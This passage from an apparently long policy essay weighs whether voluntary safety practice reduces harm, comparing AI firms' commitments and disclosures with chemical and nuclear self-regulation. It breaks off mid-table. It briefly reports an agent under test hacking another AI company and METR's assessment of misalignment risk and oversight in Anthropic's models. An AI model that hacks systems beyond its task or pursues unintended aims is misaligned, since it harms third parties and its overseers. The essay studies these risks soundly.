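Other recent models examine dangers that competitors share. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that two firms facing a common disaster can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Firms find it harder to hold a moderate pace if they can hide their capabilities. These models describe the frontier race, but the point about hiding also applies to small firms, because firms that automate invoicing will find it easier to agree on visible approval steps than on private tests.

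Experimental evidence is limited to a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. Unsafe choices raised a winner's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90 than at 60 per cent but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

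The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Among participants who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it does not prove that the rival's choice caused the participant's. But it suggests that people match a rival's carelessness even when the personal risk is severe. A manager who feels forced to drop a test should therefore check whether customers are really leaving.

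### Doing one's share when others do not

Even where competition does make care expensive, the question remains how much a firm owes while its rivals do nothing. Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, argues that the duty to promote other people's good should not become more demanding as fewer people comply. On this view, each person must do as much good as possible, but only up to the sacrifice that would be required if everyone did their part. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, presents this duty as a collective one and objects that the standard utilitarian view makes unfair demands on the people who comply.

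Suppose ten invoice firms ought to share the £100,000 cost of the common test collection, and six refuse. On Murphy's view, each of the other four would owe no more than £10,000, whereas each would owe £25,000 if they had to cover the whole shortfall. They would still have to spend their £10,000 where it did the most good, perhaps on a smaller collection.

The philosophy blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in need should not suffer for others' failings either, and that they usually have much more to lose. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with Murphy that doing more than one's share is unfair, but blames the people who shirk rather than the moral principle. In one of his examples, six children are drowning and three swimmers could each easily save two, but two of the swimmers do nothing. The remaining swimmer must save a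 third child if she can, and the other two have wronged her as well as the children they abandoned.

Each idle swimmer might say that his help would not have reduced her burden, because she would still have had to save three if he alone had joined in. Finley replies that each swimmer's failure to help contributes to her burden, much as each vote contributes to an election victory even if the candidate wins by thousands. The same reply applies to the invoice firm. If it drops its tests because its rivals have dropped theirs, it adds to the pressure on any firm that still runs them, and other firms can cite its price as part of their excuse for dropping their own.

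Finley leaves open how much slack a person must take up. He limits the duty to what the person can do at reasonable cost, and mentions Horton's view that the objection to doing more gets stronger as the extra burden grows. On such a view, the invoice firm might owe somewhat more than £10,000 if a wave of forgeries were hurting suppliers, but it would not have to pay for all ten firms.

The same limits apply when upstream developers and governments neglect their responsibilities. The invoice firm does not become responsible for work it cannot do, but their neglect gives it more reason to restrict its own product.

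Murphy's limit applies only to helping other people, so it does not cover harm that the firm itself causes. A driver whose brakes are worn can't justify driving by pointing out that other drivers' brakes are worn too. The tests and payment limits that stop version 2 from sending money to the wrong supplier prevent harm of this kind, so rivals' neglect doesn't reduce the firm's duty to provide them.

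### What the firm owes when safety adds 5 per cent to its costs

Suppose the invoice firm has annual revenue of £4 million and costs of £3.6 million. A full safety programme would add 5 per cent, or £180,000, to the firm's costs. If the firm kept its prices the same and lost no customers, its profit would fall from £400,000 to £220,000.

The firm could instead raise its prices by 4.5 per cent, so a customer who pays £1,000 a month would pay £45 more. The customer in the earlier example, who lost £9,000 a month to errors under version 2, would recover the £45 if the safety work reduced those losses by 0.5 per cent. A firm that can show customers such a saving is unlikely to lose them to a cheaper rival, but this argument does not apply to safety work that mainly benefits suppliers or the rest of the industry.

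The £180,000 pays for several kinds of work, and the firm's duty to do each of them depends on its rivals in a different way.

| Duty | What it covers | Yearly cost | If rivals do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act alone | Testing, payment limits, logs and incident reports | £70,000 | The duty remains |
| To act if enough others do | An outside audit and publication of all test results | £100,000, including lost sales | The firm may wait, but must be ready to join |
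| To help build the agreement | Drafting a common rule and sharing test methods | £10,000 | The duty remains, and matters more |

If nobody else acts, the firm is obliged to do £80,000 of safety work a year, about 2.2 per cent of its costs. If it cannot pass any of that cost on, its profit falls by a fifth, which is a real sacrifice but one the firm can bear.

The duty to act if enough others do has that condition because a firm that publishes unflattering results loses fewer sales when its rivals publish theirs too. On Murphy's view, the invoice firm need not bear the extra loss of publishing alone. Even Finley's view would excuse it from publishing alone if the loss were large and the benefit to suppliers small.

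A conditional duty can become a permanent excuse if every firm waits for the rest. Suppose ten firms would each publish their results if at least four others did. None will publish if they all keep this condition private. But if each makes a binding promise to publish once at least four others have made the same promise, all ten must publish as soon as they have promised. The duty to help build the agreement therefore includes stating publicly how many other firms would be enough, and accepting a penalty for backing out.

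The firm might reply that paying £70,000 would ruin it and that its customers would then move to a careless rival. That argument could justify dropping a check that drives away many customers and prevents few errors. It would not justify selling version 2 untested, because if the firm cannot afford to make automatic payment safe, it can stay in business by continuing to sell version 1, in which a clerk approves every payment.

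## Evidence on voluntary safety practice in AI companies

Premise 7 is that voluntary practice changes outcomes. Suppose the invoice firm announces that it will test every release on 10,000 real invoices. A researcher could ask whether the firm runs the tests, whether it publishes the results, and whether fewer payments go wrong. One firm might test thoroughly and publish nothing, while another might publish a long safety policy that its engineers never read. A firm might also do everything it promised and find that the tests prevent hardly any errors.

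Most research on AI companies measures disclosure, because outsiders can see what a company publishes but not how its engineers work. There is less evidence about companies' actual safety practices, and even less about whether those practices reduce harm.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect against theft of their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report faults and to publish what their models can and cannot do.

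Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each item, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the items. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent.

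The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, which is 17 per cent in one part of the paper and 23 per cent in another because the paper scores the data company Palantir inconsistently. The commitment to reward outside fault reports had the next lowest, at 34 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

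Adobe and Salesforce are the closest of the 16 companies to the invoice firm because they mainly sell software for particular kinds of work, though both are much larger. The table compares them with Cohere and OpenAI, whose main business is building models. The last row shows the scores without the two commitments least suited to application firms.

| Share of items satisfied (per cent) | Adobe | Salesforce | Cohere | OpenAI |
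|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight commitments | 37 | 50 | 43 | 83 |
| Red-teaming | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Rewards for fault reports | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 43 | 57 | 71 | 71 |
| Protection of model weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without the last two commitments | 30 | 48 | 39 | 83 |

Wang, Huang and colleagues agree that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other people's models, and they recommend commitments written for each role in the supply chain. But the poor fit also helped some companies, which got full scores on the commitment to mark AI-made audio and images because they made no models that generate them. Without these two commitments, the gap between OpenAI and the two application firms is slightly wider.

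Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, explains the scores better than type of business does. Its six members averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Stability AI, which builds image models, scored the same as Adobe, and Cohere scored below Salesforce. The members are large or well-funded companies under close public scrutiny, and the invoice firm has neither their resources nor that level of scrutiny.

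A zero in the table means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and some had good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme as fulfilling a commitment, but received no credit because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. A statement on its website could have changed the score without any change in its practices.

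The study also can't show that the pledge changed the companies' behaviour, because it includes no companies that declined to sign and no scores from before 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the pledge partly described what those companies were already doing.

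### What the makers of AI agents disclose

The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers eight safety topics for each of 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. Among enterprise agents, which companies use to automate business tasks, 66 per cent of the entries were empty, compared with 44 per cent among chat agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of outside testing for only three agents.

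Of these products, enterprise agents are the most like invoice software because they do similar work for similar customers. Their makers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security company tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives no method or results. A finance manager could learn from such disclosures that an auditor had approved the vendor's handling of data, but not how often the agent changes the wrong record. Breeze was also one of four agents without a documented way for users to stop them.

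The difference between enterprise and chat agents may reflect who makes an agent more than who buys it, because several of the chat agents come from the companies that build the underlying models, which publish long safety reports for other reasons. Enterprise vendors may also give customers documents under contract that they never put online. Staufer and colleagues asked every developer to correct its entries, but only four of 30 made substantive comments.

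The Index has no figures for single-domain tools such as invoice readers. It records what companies disclose, not results from its own tests of the agents, so a company with an empty entry may still have an excellent private testing programme.

The previous year's edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), reveals little more about narrow tools than its successor does. It covered more systems, 67 in all, and included some built for niche uses, such as LinkedIn's recruiting agent. But three-quarters of the systems were for software engineering or general computer use, and the selection rules excluded many customer-service agents and any system that could not carry out a diverse range of tasks. About 70 per cent of the systems covered had public documentation, but only 19 per cent had a published safety policy and 7.5 per cent had published results from internal safety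 tests.

The share of agents with published internal safety results was 7.5 per cent in the 2024 edition of the index and 17 per cent in the 2025 edition, but the difference is not evidence of progress, because the later edition used different criteria and concentrated on prominent products, whose makers publish more. Casper and colleagues worried that companies might respond to an index with perfunctory, selective disclosure, so they chose not to turn theirs into a scorecard.

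### Codes of ethics and the people who apply them

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each of which posed an ethical choice at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, and gave the others no such instruction. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

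The study gives good reason to expect no effect from displaying a general code of ethics at the invoice firm. The result does not extend to every written rule, because participants answered questions about imaginary situations after brief contact with a very general document. A rule such as "Nobody raises the payment limit without a test on 10,000 invoices" leaves a programmer much less to decide than "Avoid harm," which requires judging whether a higher limit is harmful. A colleague can also check whether the test was done.

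James Bessen, Stephen Impink and Robert Seamans surveyed young AI companies for *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022) and found that 58 per cent had adopted ethical principles. Some had also discarded training data or turned down business because of them. These steps were more common among startups that shared data with large technology companies and had experience of the EU's data protection law. Powerful partners and data protection law may therefore explain much of this practice, even though no AI law required it. The companies described their own conduct, and they may have remembered business they declined better than business they accepted.

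Larger companies often appoint ethics specialists. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers said their companies' policies, practices and outcomes had little connection with one another. Product launches took priority over their concerns, managers rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. People who raised a problem often put their careers at some risk.

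A firm of 20 people avoids some of these problems. It has few departments to reorganise, and the person who worries about wrong payments may sit beside the person who wrote the payment code. But it also launches products, and it probably has nobody whose main job is to delay a launch over safety concerns.

Firms that build on other companies' models may also leave safety to others in the supply chain. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought they lacked the power to address the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, or that doing so was not their job. Because they assembled systems from existing parts, they tended to assume that someone earlier or later in the chain would deal with the harm. An engineer at the invoice firm could easily think the same way, leaving misread decimals to the upstream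 developer and wrong payments to the customer's finance manager.

Michael Madaio and colleagues give some reason for optimism in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn scattered individual efforts into a routine and give a worried employee a recognised reason to speak up, if it fitted how their team already worked. These were opinions about a tool still being designed, and the study did not test whether products became fairer. Together with the other interviews, the study suggests that a practice is more likely to last if it is a step in the release process than if it depends on one employee championing it.

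### Does the practice reduce risk?

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot provided an unusually direct measurement of a voluntary precaution. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, and it also tested a version trained with that material included. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other version. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

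Comparing two versions of one model gives much better evidence than comparing two companies, which differ in many ways besides their safety practices. The precaution clearly reduced a dangerous ability. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent of the tasks. The cuts removed fewer than 10 of the roughly 57 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained, so an attacker who had been using K3 still received a far more capable tool.

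Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, a narrower aim than preventing attacks. Constantin reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts, at 90.5 per cent, but scored 81 per cent with them, so the cuts achieved their purpose relative to DeepSeek's model. The benefit is limited, because an attacker can use the more capable DeepSeek model instead. Anyone who downloads Moonshot's weights could also try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning.

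None of these figures measures the number of attacks. A drop from 90.5 to 81 per cent might prevent many break-ins if attackers depend on the hardest tasks, or almost none if the easier ones are enough. Similarly, if the invoice firm halved its error rate on a test set, the effect on suppliers would depend on which errors it had eliminated.

The Moonshot case also shows how poorly disclosure can predict conduct. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al.) found public information from Moonshot on only one of the eight safety topics, tying it for last place. Less than a year later, the company gave up some of its model's performance for safety and published the size of the loss.

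Low risk can have causes other than good safety practice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged its evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

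This matters a good deal for premise 7. Anthropic has one of the industry's most elaborate voluntary safety programmes, and its models had caused no catastrophe. On METR's account, however, a company with similar models and a much weaker programme could have had the same record, so the record alone doesn't show that the programme worked. Similarly, version 1 of a firm's invoice software may have a good payment record because of the clerk's approval rather than the firm's tests, and the firm would discover this only after removing the clerk.

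Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their review, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered risks from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

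In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and any authority it has depends on Anthropic's continued permission. These are good reasons not to treat METR's approval as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to dismiss its criticisms, since a reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill risks losing it by finding fault. If a firm cannot afford an auditor, even an engineer from a friendly competitor might notice a risk that the firm's own staff had explained away.

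Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions comes closer to measuring actual harm. In those sessions, harm was less often severe with the automated check than with manual approval. If the check itself caused the difference, rather than the kind of user who chose it, then a voluntary safety practice reduced harm while also helping the product act with less human approval. Premise 7 could then be true of accidents but false of the move toward autonomy.

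### How long commitments last

A company can drop a voluntary safety practice even if it works. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development and release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the model reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the company's case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and government action on safety had been slow. Third, one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models. For example, according to a RAND report it cited, protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible"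 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also cited competition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company holds that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

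People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change from an insider's point of view, Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned in its text that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The post also concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a promise that a company may withdraw when rivals do less gives the public little protection in a race, when the public would most want it.

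The rest of the policy had a better record. Anthropic says these parts led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, as part of safeguards it activated in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first version, and that the principles behind such policies later informed laws in California, New York and the EU. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, and the other companies might have written policies anyway. But it is a plausible example of one firm's practice spreading to others and then into law, the kind of influence premise 3 relies on.

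GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it withdrew its commitment to pause. It gave up a promise about the future whose burden could be enormous and depended on what rivals did. For the invoice firm, the equivalent of an existing safeguard would be a daily payment limit that already works, and the equivalent of the promise would be a pledge not to sell version 3 until the whole industry has solved forgery. The firm is more likely to keep the limit than the pledge when business is bad.

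Even so, outsiders find it hard to rely on a policy that is revised often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A customer of the invoice firm would struggle to plan around approval rules that changed so often, even if each change was good.

Companies have also slowed development without promising to in advance. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports. A month earlier, an agent under test had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). A public failure may therefore influence a company more than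 its written policy does, but only after someone has been harmed.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used six tests from political theory to compare the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments with five other ways of governing AI or similar risks. The voluntary commitments failed four tests, more than any other arrangement. They failed on accountability, for example, because no outside body could make a laboratory justify a change to its policy or penalize it for the change. US regulation of AI medical devices, most of which are narrow tools, did much better, with strong ratings for accountability and for the power to correct or withdraw a product.

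That contrast suggests binding law can govern narrow products well. But the ratings are one person's judgements about institutions, not counts of injuries. Rost also notes that the voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems, so their poor ratings could come from the difficulty of overseeing such systems as well as from the lack of legal force. A voluntary rule for invoice software might be easier to check.

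### Measuring harm in small firms

None of these studies followed small or specialised firms to see whether harm fell after they adopted a safety practice. Casper and colleagues left records of real-world incidents out of their index. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, relies largely on news coverage, so it is unlikely to include harms as small as a plumber waiting six weeks for £400. The direct evidence for premise 7 is therefore weakest for the firms the argument is about.

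One firm could not supply the missing evidence from its own records of serious incidents. Suppose a typical invoice-automation firm has one such incident every two years, and a safety programme would prevent 30 per cent of them. The average time between incidents would then rise from two years to about three, and the firm could wait decades to see a convincing difference.

An insurer or trade association could pool the records of 100 firms with the programme and 100 similar firms without it. The expected number of serious incidents in one year would be about 35 for the firms with the programme and 50 for those without it, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. After three years, the expected totals would be about 105 and 150, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

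The comparison would still mislead if careful firms were more likely to join the programme, since they would have had fewer incidents anyway. The association could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which volunteers start in the first year and which start later.

Better records can also make a successful programme look like a failure. Suppose version 2 pays 20 bills twice each month, and the firm knows about only the 5 that customers notice. The firm then adds a payment log and a check that together prevent half the duplicates and reveal all the rest. Actual errors fall from 20 to 10 a month, but known errors rise from 5 to 10. A fair comparison would use the same detection method before and after, such as an outside audit of the same number of payments from each period.

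## Evidence from voluntary programmes in other industries

Companies in the chemical and nuclear industries have reported pollution, accidents and shutdowns for decades. Researchers can therefore study whether voluntary programmes in these industries reduced harm, not only whether companies published what they promised. In the chemical industry, they can also compare companies that joined a programme with those that did not.

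### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

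Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no required level of performance. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed yearly self-assessments that no outsider had to verify, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

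King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that American manufacturers must file each year. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. A large fibre factory could be cleaner than expected even if it polluted more than a small paint factory.

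King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more than expected when it began and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. But few firms joined or left during the period, so that comparison rested on little data. Neither method produced evidence that members improved faster.

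Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention toward the companies outside it. A company with a poor record could join and look much like its cleaner competitors without doing much else.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to others rose after a major industry crisis and fell after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members may have gained this protection without earning it, since a programme can evidently repair an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution.

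### Correcting for who joins

A simple comparison of members with non-members overstates a programme's effect if careful companies are more likely to join. If companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, the same comparison will make a useful programme look useless.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove both biases with data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. Since the Louisiana plant would have joined for reasons unrelated to its own emissions, comparing it with similar non-member plants would be fairer.

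Their main estimate was that pollution intensity, meaning toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, was about 5 per cent higher at member plants. The margin of error ran from 2 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, so the programme may have had no effect. In several versions of the model that let the effect change over time, intensity was 7 to 9 per cent higher among members, though these results were statistically significant only by a lenient test. The average plant was reducing its intensity by about 6 per cent a year, so an increase of 7 to 9 per cent would cancel more than a year's progress.

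The version they published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and put the increase at 15.1 per cent. The size of the effect depends on the data and method, but none of their main estimates shows a reduction. Their method would miss any improvement that the programme prompted among non-members.

Voluntary programmes run by governments have a mixed record too. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme asked companies to halve their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. A review by EPA (2016) cites an early study in which participants cut emissions more than non-participants did, and later studies that found little evidence of an effect.

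### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, obtained a much better result when they studied accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members of Responsible Care had more of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 for non-members, but they also ran more hazardous plants. After correcting for this and for the decision to join, the researchers estimated that the programme reduced members' accidents by 69 per cent, to 1.32 per 100 plants a year from the 4.31 they would have had without it.

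That figure is probably too precise. The whole sample contained only 304 accidents, and the result passes only the lenient test of significance. The researchers also analysed a subset of the accidents: leaks, fires, explosions and breaches of related safety rules. They estimated that members would have had 6.70 of these per 100 plants without the programme. A subset cannot exceed the total, which they put at 4.31, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. A different method, matching each member plant with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but nobody can say with confidence how many.

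Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by who gains and who pays. An explosion injures a company's own workers, damages its equipment and raises its insurance and legal costs. They estimate the property damage alone at about $26 million per accident. Workers have good reason to cooperate with a safety drive, and much of the improvement comes from closer attention by managers, which costs little. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, while most of the benefit goes to people who live nearby.

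Visibility probably matters as well. The chief executives of leading firms pressed lagging firms at quarterly regional meetings, where an executive could hardly deny a fire. Years of slightly excessive emissions, however, appear only as numbers that few people can interpret.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

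From 2005, the association addressed the programme's most obvious weakness by requiring every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that the requirement had no significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found none on emissions. This may be because the auditors certified management practices rather than results. Customers of an invoice firm certified under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 could likewise see no improvement in results.

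### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. All 22 companies licensed to run commercial nuclear plants in the United States are members. INPO sets standards that often go beyond the law, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

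INPO sends each plant a team that includes specialists on loan from other companies' plants. The team watches the staff at work, then gives the company a written report and a numerical rating. INPO later checks whether the company has fixed the problems. It keeps the reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but it gives copies to the insurer its members jointly own, and the results affect each member's premiums.

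If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Members therefore face real penalties. In the model from Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, pledges between racing firms also needed penalties to hold.

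The nuclear industry's record since 1979 is good. INPO reports that the typical plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and workplace accident rates are near record lows. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

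The evidence on INPO is more favourable than the evidence on Responsible Care, but it is weaker. All the operators joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this makes the effects of such programmes hard to identify. Other factors may also explain some of the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Operators also had a financial motive to avoid emergency shutdowns, as an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million. Because the ratings are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor ratings later improved more than the rest. Given its methods, INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

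### Reactor startups hesitate to join

New nuclear companies may soon provide the missing non-members. In April 2026, Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy programme for new reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

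Many of these companies had never built a reactor, so staying out did not mean they were running one carelessly. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies that were considering closer ties. But Jeff Place, the INPO executive in charge of industry strategy, said in an interview (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that INPO had had little contact with some reactor developers, many of them makers of very small reactors. He also described the companies' wish to protect their designs as a complication.

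Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, explained in a talk titled *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why other industries would find INPO hard to copy. Its founders had just been through the same crisis, Three Mile Island. They competed little because they served different regions, and they used nearly identical technology with few trade secrets. The startups have different designs, compete for investors and were founded after Three Mile Island. In these respects they are more like software firms than like the electricity companies that founded INPO.

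The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If newcomers do not join INPO, a regulator that relies on voluntary oversight could inspect less while more companies operate without that oversight. This is one way voluntary practice could weaken the law.

### Random inspections in California

The best evidence on compulsory inspection comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

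Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. The researchers found no detectable effect on employment, sales or the companies' survival. The agency randomly selected the workplaces it inspected, so the result does not depend on which companies cared most about safety. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims, so fuller record-keeping after an inspection would not distort the comparison.

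The study measures the effect of inspections by inspectors who can impose fines. The same safety laws applied to both groups, so it does not compare law with voluntary practice. Employers already had some financial reason to prevent injuries, which cost them money through insurance and lost work. Inspections still prevented more injuries, so this incentive had not been enough to prevent all avoidable ones.

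### Would the same conditions hold for narrow automation?

The chemical and nuclear records suggest four conditions that help a voluntary programme reduce harm. These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are closer to informed guesses than laws. The table applies them to invoice software.

| Condition | Chemical pollution | Chemical accidents | Nuclear power | Invoice software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
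| The company bears much of the harm | No | Yes | Yes | Little: customers and suppliers bear most of it |
| Informed people can see poor performance | Partly, from emissions reports | Yes | Yes, through inspections | Rarely |
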